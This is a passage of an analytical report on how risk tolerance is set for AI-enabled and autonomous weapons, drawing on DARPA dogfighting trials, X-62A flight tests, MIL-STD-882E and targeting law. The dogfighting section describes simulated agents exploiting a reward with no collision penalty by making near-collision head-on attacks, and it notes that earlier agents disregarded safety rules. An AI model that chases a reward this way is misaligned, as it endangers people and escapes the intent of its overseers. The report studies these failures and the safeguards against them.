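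They also assume that all costs are in money. Paté-Cornell makes a similar simplification by measuring every outcome in one unit. A developer can measure the loss of a drone in money, but there is no agreed way to weigh a civilian's death against a destroyed launcher, and the law of war does not let a commander offset extra civilian deaths with military gains elsewhere. Civilian deaths may need their own constraint instead of being added to the total.

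Majumdar and Pavone show that on a long mission, a planner who applies CVaR to the final outcome can reject a plan at launch but find it acceptable one step later, whatever happens during that step. They recommend assessing risk one step at a time and using each result to assess the step before it. This makes the decisions consistent, but an official would find the resulting measure, built from hundreds of nested ones, much harder to understand than "the average of the worst tenth of missions".

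### Head-on attacks in a simulator

The AlphaDogfight Trials, run in 2020 by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), showed how strongly the choice of reward can affect a machine's tactics. Eight teams' AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. In the August final, an agent from the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4, then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account from the organisers' side, attributes much of the Heron agent's success to aggressive, highly accurate gun attacks from the front.

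Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). American pilots in training normally may not face each other directly or come within 500 feet. The distance prevents accidents and keeps pilots from flying into the debris of an aircraft they have just destroyed.

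The simulator's scoring encouraged such attacks. An aircraft did damage by pointing its nose almost exactly at its opponent from between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and it did ten times as much damage per second at 500 feet as at 2,750. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. Neither rule penalized an aircraft for nearly hitting its opponent or flying through its wreckage.

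Lockheed's team published the reward formulas for its second-placed agent, which also beat the pilot 5–0, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021). The agent had three separately trained flying styles and a fourth program that chose among them several times a second. One style earned rewards for getting behind the opponent and lost points for coming too close. For the other two, the team instead used a simpler reward for pointing at the opponent and no penalty for closeness. Those two learned to attack "from all sides, including head on".

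These two styles also show how a weight can encode a risk attitude. Their rewards had the same components but weighted shots differently. The "conservative" style gave a shot a weight of 3 at any distance, while the "aggressive" style gave it a weight of 2 at 2,900 feet, rising to 4 at 1,000 feet. The aggressive style learned to take the most damaging shots even when they left it open to a counter-attack.

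Pope and colleagues also penalised low flying. The penalty was close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,000. This discouraged low flying but did not prevent it, and one early version of the agent, which had the penalty at both levels of its training, still lost 7 of 300 test fights by flying below the limit. The version that entered the final lost none of its 300 that way. By the same calculation as for false alarms, that result supports a claim that the true rate of such losses is no more than about 1 percent.

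Lockheed's formulas cannot prove that Heron's agent learned its tactic for the same reason, but both agents trained for a contest with the same scoring. DeMay and colleagues warn that developers who add rewards for behaviour they consider good often encourage behaviour they did not intend. In this case, there was also no penalty for endangering the aircraft.

Whether the head-on attack was a mistake depends on what the aircraft is for. An air force might be willing to trade a cheap drone for an enemy fighter, in which case a rule meant to protect pilots would be needlessly cautious. The same attack would be reckless in a crewed F-16. Someone should decide whether losing the aircraft is an acceptable trade and score collisions accordingly, rather than discover the agent's risk tolerance from its behaviour.

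### Training rules on the X-62A

DARPA then flew AI agents on a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that the agents of 2020 had not learned to follow safety guidelines or combat training rules. For the real flights, the team trained agents to follow such rules and tested whether they did. The rules covered collision avoidance, the aircraft's physical limits, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

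The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a human-piloted F-16, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose encounters in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots on board the X-62A could take control but did not need to during the dogfights.

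The tests therefore still included head-on encounters, but at twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes. The altitude limit was also much stricter than in the simulator. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet among the criteria for breaking off a fight.

According to The Debrief, Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force's test pilot school, said that the agents committed "no violations of the training rules" during the campaign. This is good evidence that a learning agent can fight within rules that its predecessors ignored, but weaker evidence about how rarely it would break them. Even if all 21 flights had been independent trials of the same software, a clean record would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 13 percent of flights. The software also changed between flights, so an agent's success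 on one version is weaker evidence about the next.

It is also unclear from the public descriptions how the rules were built into the system. An agent might lose points for a violation, in which case it could still break a rule for a large enough reward, or separate software might block the manoeuvre. The tests were also easier than war in important respects. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. Testing has continued, and in February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced a successful trial of missile-evasion software on the aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

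### Limits outside the objective function

Engineers can put a separate safety program between the agent and the aircraft so that safety doesn't depend on the reward alone. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) identifies safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test in which training would treat safety limits as desirable but not required, and a separate program would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a marked area. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which such a program kept an X-62A flown by a learned controller from colliding with another aircraft.

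A more recent version has flown on the real X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software called Guardrails that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin along the predicted path is h. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command, giving the escape command a weight of

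w = exp(−βh)

where β is a positive number that sets how late the software steps in. If β is 1, the escape command has a weight of 5 percent at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and 100 percent when no margin is left. The formula contains no term for what the pilot or agent hopes to gain, so no reward can outweigh the limit.

The team tested Guardrails in September 2024 with a human pilot, not an AI agent, at the controls. In 14 tests over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and the people in it. In one test, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and then dive out of that band. In another, the software never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the aircraft briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands with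 a slight delay.

Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 tests as successes, and an overshoot that small may not matter. But it shows that a mathematical guarantee applies to a model of the aircraft, which in this case treated the F-16 as a single point and ignored wind. Engineers who need an aircraft never to exceed 4 g would have to set the software's limit lower, and the margin they chose would again depend on how much risk they accept.

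This approach works best for quantities that an aircraft can measure, such as height, position and acceleration, and commanders' mission limits often take the same form. Developers can also write "never attack a civilian lorry" as a hard constraint, but a drone has no instrument that detects whether a vehicle is a civilian lorry, so it can apply the constraint only to its classifier's estimate. If the classifier gives a civilian lorry a score of 0.99 as a launcher, the drone can attack it and still satisfy the constraint.

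## Who accepts the remaining risk when a system is fielded?

The hypothetical drone may attack a civilian lorry even with a well-chosen threshold and hard limits on its behaviour. An official has to accept that residual risk before a unit receives the drone. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets out the American procedure. It applies to every kind of military equipment, and Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous weapons to follow it.

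### Severity, probability and the matrix

The standard concerns mishaps, which are events that unintentionally cause death, injury or damage. Engineers first place each possible mishap in one of four severity categories.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
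| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

Meeting one criterion is enough to place an accident in a category, and there are further criteria for environmental damage. A crash that destroys an empty $10 million aircraft is therefore in the same category as one that kills one person or fifty.

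Engineers then estimate how probable the mishap is and read the risk level off a matrix.

| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
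| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", applies only to hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard into it. Most of the figures come from an optional appendix. A programme without good data may instead use verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for a remote mishap.

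No risk level in the matrix rules out fielding a system. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition contains no number, so two officials could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and both comply with the standard. The matrix determines how senior the official must be, but whether to accept the risk depends on that official's own risk tolerance.

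### One hazard, several answers

Suppose the hazard is that the drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher and attacks it. Someone could die, so the severity is catastrophic. At the stricter setting, the drone has a 62 percent chance of at least one false alarm per mission. If every false alarm leads to an attack, the mishap is frequent and the risk is high.

Suppose the developers improve the classifier until its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000. The risk level then depends on whether they measure probability per missile firing, per flight hour, over the life of one item, or in another way the standard allows.

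| Unit of exposure | Chance of a wrongful attack | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle examined | 0.001% | Remote | Serious |
| One mission | 0.98% | Occasional | High |
| Fifty missions | 39% | Frequent | High |

The drone is equally dangerous in all three rows, but a less senior official can accept the risk in the first row. The Department of Defense requires each programme to document its numerical definitions, so a careful reviewer could notice the choice.

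The next step is to choose safeguards, which the standard ranks by effectiveness. The best option is a design that removes the hazard, such as an unarmed drone that only reports launchers. It is followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on that last group alone when a mishap could be catastrophic or critical, so an instruction to "take care near villages" would not be enough for the drone.

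Suppose developers add an abort command, and tests suggest that operators use it in time to stop 90 percent of wrongful attacks. The chance of a wrongful attack per mission falls from 0.98 to 0.098 percent, which is just inside the remote band, and the risk drops from high to serious. If operators stop only 89 percent, the chance is 0.108 percent and the risk is still high. A test with a few dozen operators would be too small to distinguish 89 percent from 90 percent.

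To lower the risk to medium, the developers would have to show that a wrongful attack happens on fewer than one mission in a million. Without the abort command, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in a billion, and demonstrating that would take about 3 billion trials without an error. A program that rates such a hazard as medium is therefore almost certainly relying on engineering judgement rather than test results.

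### Software that acts by itself

The Department of Defense concedes that the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine, so engineers also consider how much control the software has over dangerous hardware.

| Software control category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hardware, with no planned way for anyone or anything else to detect a problem and safely prevent a mishap |
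| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or shows an operator information that requires immediate action |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent protections |
| 4. Influential | Provides safety information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap |
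| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information |

"Autonomous" has a different meaning here than in Directive 3000.09. A drone that selects its own targets while an operator watches is an autonomous weapon under the directive. Its software could still be in category 2 if an independent safety mechanism has enough time to stop an attack.

Engineers combine the category with the severity to decide how thoroughly to check the software. For autonomous software that could cause a catastrophic or critical mishap, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this work, they must record a high risk. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask a senior official to accept the risk.

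This rule shows when a test is missing, but it measures the team's effort better than the system's performance. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about which lorries it will mistake for launchers, because that depends on millions of numbers learned from data. A team could complete the required analysis and still not know the drone's false-alarm rate in dust or snow. Only the safety tests could reveal that rate, and the standard does not specify how many trials they should include.

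### Who signs

The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), also known as Instruction 5000.88, assigns each risk level to an official.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a service or agency | Yes |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
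| Medium or low | Program manager, who runs one programme | No |

The user representative speaks for the units that will use the system and must be at a level equivalent to the official who signs. An acceptance applies to a particular configuration of the system. If a mishap or complaint later reveals a new hazard, or shows that a known one is worse than expected, someone has to accept the revised risk.

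The program manager is also responsible for cost and schedule. If the manager's team rates a hazard as medium instead of serious, the manager can accept it without asking a superior or the users, which is a reason to check borderline ratings closely. Some organisations also keep central records. The U.S. Air Force's safety rules for its Life Cycle Management Center (2023) required a database of the risks accepted by the two kinds of official senior to the program manager.

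No one represents the civilians in the search area, although the procedure gives soldiers a representative. Change 1 to the standard, issued in September 2023, partly addressed this by adding civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The plan behind the change called for safety reviews to consider features that protect civilians, such as a way to abort an attack after launch. The change did not give anyone the job of agreeing to a risk on civilians' behalf.

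Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E appears to be still in force. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists it as the most current edition, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) still referred to MIL-STD-882E in safety rules dated May 2026. A new edition, 882F, may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would prepare the new edition if the department's standardization council approved. Instruction 5000.88 is also unchanged, according to a list in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* that runs to August 2026. The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.

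The offices around these rules have changed more than the rules themselves. The U.S. Army's (2025) supply chain directive gives duties to "portfolio acquisition executives", a title that does not appear in Instruction 5000.88. The standard defines the user representative through JCIDS, a requirements process that the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to senior leaders. Vincent (2026) described a further reorganisation that December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until the department updates the instruction, programmes will have to work out which of the new officials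 may accept which risks.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), some autonomous weapons need additional approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

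Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

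The hypothetical drone searches for launchers instead of defending anything, so it would need both reviews. At the first, the officials would check that the design and the plan for using it accounted for risks to non-targets. At the second, before fielding, they would verify that tests had assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers could reprogram it quickly if it misbehaved. They would also check that trained operators could understand its screen, and that someone would watch for changes in its surroundings or data that might cause failures. None of these requirements sets a maximum error rate.

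An approval covers only the weapon and the uses that the officials reviewed. If developers substantially changed the drone's algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings, for example by adapting it to hunt vehicles in cities, they would need new approvals.

The directive is less restrictive than its reputation might suggest. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

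The 2023 text was still current in the Department of War's list of directives in *DoW Issuances*, which has entries up to June 2026. The update the White House ordered in 2026 could change who reviews these weapons or which ones are exempt.

### Is the weapon lawful?

Legal review is separate from risk acceptance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the weapon's use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful even if an official is willing to accept the risk.

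The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol. It reviews weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development begins and a completed one before fielding.

Lawyers cannot properly review the weapon without the developers' test results, and tests in open desert would give them little evidence of whether the drone could be used lawfully in a town. The treaty sets no acceptable error rate, so lawyers have to judge whether the weapon's expected use is lawful and what restrictions it needs. A software update after the review can also change how the weapon selects targets.

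### Britain's duty holders

Britain gives more of the responsibility to the commanders of those who use the equipment. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the document meant to show the aircraft was safe was badly flawed. It left many hazards unresolved, and preparing it had become a paperwork exercise because of widespread confidence that the Nimrod was safe.

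The Ministry of Defence introduced duty holders for military aviation, named people who are personally accountable for risks to life from the aircraft they operate. They sit at three levels, from the head of a service down to officers such as station commanders. They must be satisfied that each risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting a further safeguard unless the money, time and effort it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot justify a risk must stop the activity or refer the decision upwards.

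The American standard requires the lowest acceptable risk within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, so a program manager can more easily reject a safeguard because it would cause a delay. The American official who signs for the risk also belongs to the organisation that buys the weapon, while a British duty holder is responsible for the people who use it and may therefore be more attentive to their safety. However, duty holders deal mainly with accidents, and the duty holder system was not designed to deal with the questions raised by lawful use of force against an enemy.

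In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence added a policy for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and to manage ethical risks throughout a system's life, alongside the existing safety and legal procedures. A named person is therefore responsible for questions that a safety engineer might overlook, such as whether a system performs worse for some groups of people. Like the American rules, the policy leaves much to that person's judgement.

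### The 2026 strategy and independent testing

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) openly changed its risk tolerance, telling senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. It also gives no estimate of either risk, so the statement is an instruction about priorities rather than a conclusion from evidence.

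The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where leaders should remove "blockers". It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also requires contracts for AI services to permit any lawful use and sets a target of deploying the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release.

The power to waive requirements could have large effects. On a literal reading, the board could waive parts of MIL-STD-882E, Directive 3000.09 and the list of officials who accept risk, because these are the department's own rules. It cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for the largest weapon programmes. The memorandum does not mention the three departmental rules or explain how the board's power relates to the directive's narrower waiver for urgent need.

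The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has to establish this board. Under Directive 3000.09, the same official oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Under Secretary is therefore responsible both for setting safety requirements and for removing requirements that slow deployment. This official may be well placed to tell a useful test from a pointless one, but is also under pressure to show fast progress because the memorandum calls for monthly progress reports.

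The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could act as a check. It oversees realistic tests of major weapons and does not answer to their developers. But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work.

The written requirements did not shrink as the office's staff did. According to DAU, the department issued a new instruction on operational testing in December 2024 and a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025. Directive 3000.09 still requires the office to evaluate whether autonomous weapons under its oversight have been tested rigorously enough. With a smaller staff, the office has to examine fewer systems, examine each one less closely, or rely more on the developers' own results.

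Frequent updates require more testing. If the drone received a new classifier every month, testers would need about 3,000 more error-free trials each time to support the same claim of a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate. Simulation could make this practical, and one of the memorandum's projects is meant to speed it up, but testers would still have to show that the simulated lorries resembled real ones.

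### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

The argument for fielding systems quickly is that troops go without their protection until they arrive, and that delay can be deadly. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles a top priority until 2007, and in the meantime roadside bombs killed troops in less protected vehicles. Safety testing was not the main cause of that delay.

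Officials now make a similar argument about defences against drones. A spokesperson for their task force said that a threat this fast left no room for "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memorandum intended to reform the lengthy approval processes for these weapons.

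There is a strong case for fielding counter-drone weapons quickly, because a base without them is exposed every day and their targets are machines. But many of these weapons are already exempt from senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision, so they are a weak argument for relaxing that review for weapons that search for targets far from any base.

Whether to delay fielding a system for more testing depends partly on how many deaths the testing would prevent and how long the system would be used. Suppose a fleet of drones would prevent 14 deaths a month by destroying launchers and cause 2 by mistake. A month's delay would then result in 12 more deaths on balance. If the extra testing led to changes that halved the mistaken deaths, it would save one life a month and make up for the delay after a year of use. It would save more lives than the delay lost if the fleet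 served for ten years, but fewer if the war ended in six months.

This calculation treats all deaths as interchangeable, but they are not fully interchangeable under the law of war or in most people's view. It also assumes that officials know the figures before the tests. If the fleet actually caused 20 mistaken deaths a month, fielding it early would kill more people than it saved, and without tests officials might not find out until those people were dead.

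The argument against haste is that it transfers risk from the people who develop and approve a weapon to the people who use it or live near its targets. The January memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators receive new AI capabilities and report problems within days. This can reveal faults that no test range would, and soldiers may reasonably prefer an imperfect defence to none. But the soldiers then do some of the testers' work, and a fault that would have caused a failed test during development could kill one of them. Civilians in the weapon's search area bear the same risk and cannot report problems or refuse the risk.

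Officials can shorten the process without hiding that users take on risk. Under MIL-STD-882E, a program that skips the most demanding software checks has to record a high risk, and a senior official has to accept it with the users' agreement. This can be quick, and it leaves a record of who decided and what they knew. If a board instead waives the requirement to assess the risk, the weapon may reach its users just as quickly, but nobody has to estimate the danger or tell them about it.

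## How do commanders turn risk tolerance into operating limits?

A commander whose unit has received the hypothetical drone can set operating limits, which restrict where, when, against what or for how long the drone may act. By then, the commander usually cannot retrain the classifier or rewrite the objective function. Software enforces some operating limits, while others depend on people following orders.

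| Limit | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay inside one valley | Software, using the drone's measured position |
| Duration | Stop searching after two hours | Software, using a clock |
| Target type | Attack only missile launchers | Software, but only as well as the classifier recognises launchers |
| Number of attacks | Make four attacks, then wait for the operator | Software, or a crew that loads only four missiles |
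| Weapon control status | Attack only what is positively identified as hostile | Orders to crews, or software if developers built a matching mode |
| When to ask a human | Request permission for doubtful vehicles | Software sends the request, and orders tell the operator what to check |
| When to abort | Turn back if the radio link fails or a bus stops beside the target | Software for the lost link, the operator for the bus |

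Commanders need to know which limits are in the software. An order to keep away from a school has no effect on a drone unless someone enters the school's coordinates. Software limits can fail too, such as when an enemy sends false satellite signals and the drone misjudges its position.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that all existing autonomous weapons let a person restrict where, when, for how long and against what they operate. Some also deactivate themselves, cancel the mission or self-destruct in situations they were not programmed for. Armed forces can also control the surroundings, for example by warning civilian aircraft to avoid an air-defence system. But fences and warning signs failed to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines,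 which a 1997 treaty prohibits.

Weapon control status is an order, used mainly in air defence, that tells crews how sure they must be of a target's identity before they fire. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons free" can make sense in airspace closed to civilian traffic, but in the drone's search area it would permit attacks on any lorry that the drone did not recognise as friendly.

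### A smaller search area

Suppose the drone's developers have chosen the looser classifier setting, which detects 90 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of other vehicles. Reconnaissance suggests that one zone contains 15 of the 20 launchers but only 100 of the 980 other vehicles. The commander can confine the drone to that zone.

| Setting and area | Launchers detected | False alarms | Share of detections that are false |
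|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, whole area | 18 | 9.8 | 35% |
| Stricter, whole area | 14 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Looser, zone only | 13.5 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Stricter, zone only | 10.5 | 0.1 | 1% |

A commander who draws a boundary gets almost the same result as the developers would have got by using the stricter setting over the whole area. The boundary helps because launchers make up 13 percent of the vehicles in the zone but only 2 percent of those in the whole area. But the five launchers outside the zone are safe from attack, and an enemy who discovers the boundary can move more launchers out of the zone.

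The zone can also determine whether the drone is worth using at all. For someone who thinks a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss, using the drone over the whole area was much worse than never attacking, even at the stricter setting. Inside the zone, the stricter setting leaves an average of 9.5 launchers undestroyed and raises an average of 0.1 false alarms. Counting each undestroyed launcher as 1 and each false alarm as 100, the total is 19.5, compared with 20 for never attacking. The drone is therefore barely acceptable to that person, and a slightly higher false-alarm rate would make it unacceptable.

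These benefits depend on the reconnaissance being current. Suppose most of the launchers left overnight and only 3 remain among the 100 other vehicles. At its looser setting, the drone would detect slightly fewer than 3 launchers on average and still raise 1 false alarm, so more than a quarter of its attacks would be mistaken.

Long missions make this problem worse, because the commander's information gets older and new vehicles arrive. If 50 more lorries enter the zone each hour, a two-hour search gives the drone 200 chances to raise a false alarm instead of 100, and the expected number of false alarms doubles from 1 to 2.

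After the 1991 Gulf War, developers designed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper by former Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

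If the drone does have a data link, the commander can have it refer doubtful vehicles to an operator. Suppose it attacks by itself only when a vehicle passes the stricter threshold, and requests permission when a vehicle passes only the looser one. In the zone, the operator would receive about four requests per mission, three for launchers and one for another vehicle. An operator who judged all of them correctly would get the looser setting's 13.5 detections with the stricter setting's 0.1 false alarms. The smaller zone also reduces the operator's workload, because over the whole area the operator would receive about 13 requests, 9 of them for vehicles that are not launchers.

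The commander must also decide what the drone should do if nobody answers its request. If it holds fire, the launcher may escape. If it attacks anyway, the request is no safeguard when the link is down, and an enemy who is jamming the link may also be trying to deceive the drone.

### How much damage can a failing weapon do?

All these calculations assume that the drone works as well as it did in tests. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that the risk of an autonomous weapon depends on how likely it is to fail and on its "damage potential", which is how much damage it can do before someone corrects it. Damage potential grows with the power of the weapon's warheads, the speed of its attacks, the amount of ammunition it carries, the distance it can travel and the time people need to notice and stop a failure.

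Scharre illustrated the argument with a hypothetical case of four weapons that attack radars. All four use the same targeting software, which starts to mistake civilian equipment for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What limits the damage |
|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | It flies for about four and a half minutes, sees only a small area and explodes once |
| Harpy, a drone that searches for a radar and crashes into it | It can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but also explodes only once |
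| Reusable drone that needs approval for each attack | The operator can refuse further attacks after the first mistake |
| Reusable drone that needs no approval | It can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles |

The software is equally unreliable in all four, so a commander cannot judge how dangerous a weapon is from its error rate alone. The number of weapons in use also matters, because drones with the same software could all fail at once, whereas people tend to make different mistakes.

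A cap on attacks limits the damage a faulty drone can do. Suppose a drone sent to attack launchers has a fault that makes it treat every vehicle as one. If it must stop after four attacks until the operator authorises more, it can make at most four mistaken attacks before someone has a chance to intervene, whatever its error rate. Ten drones with the same fault, each with its own cap of four, could make 40 mistaken attacks, so a commander who sends a group needs a cap for the whole group.

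The cap slows the mission somewhat, because the drone would normally make 14 or 15 attacks in the zone and the operator would have to renew its permission three times. But each pause also lets the operator check for a fault. When the drone is working properly, about 7 percent of its attacks in the zone are mistaken, and the chance that two or more of the first four are mistaken is less than 3 percent. An operator who sees two burning lorries therefore has good reason to end the mission. To make this check, the operator needs a camera or another aircraft that can show what the drone has hit.

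CNAS's paper argues that close supervision can be impractical. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small weapons that each find and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. The paper warns that if every weapon needed someone able to stop it, commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill more civilians. This is a strong argument against requiring approval for each attack, but a weak one against caps on the number of weapons or the area they can reach, because the CBU-105 is already limited to 40 weapons and about 15 acres.

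### The legal rule of proportionality

A drone that attacks only launchers can still kill civilians, because a launcher may be parked beside a house. The classifier's false-alarm rate does not measure this harm. To judge it, the commander has to apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

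The proportionality rule sets no numerical limit on civilian harm because both the expected harm and the anticipated military advantage vary from case to case. An attack expected to kill three bystanders might be lawful if it stopped a launcher about to fire on a crowded city, but unlawful if the launcher was broken and would take months to repair. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains that the legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would have decided in similar conditions. Reasonable commanders can disagree, so their own risk tolerance influences their decisions to some extent within the legal limits.

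Autonomy makes this judgement harder because the commander has to make it before anyone knows which launchers the drone will find. Scharre notes that someone who fires a HARM can consider what is near the radar it is aimed at, while someone who launches a Harpy can judge only the general risk of attacking radars in the area. One solution is to draw the drone's zone so that an attack on a launcher anywhere inside it would be proportionate. If a launcher might be parked beside a hospital, the commander would have to exclude the land around it, even if most of the zone is empty.

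Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make these judgements. The ICRC holds that the design and use of AI systems must enable combatants to make them. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but not that a human perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well or better. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the law restricts when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons but does not support a blanket ban. The dispute makes little difference for the invented drone, because it can estimate whether a vehicle is a launcher but not how much destroying it would help the war effort, so a person has to judge that.

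### Casualty estimates and cut-offs

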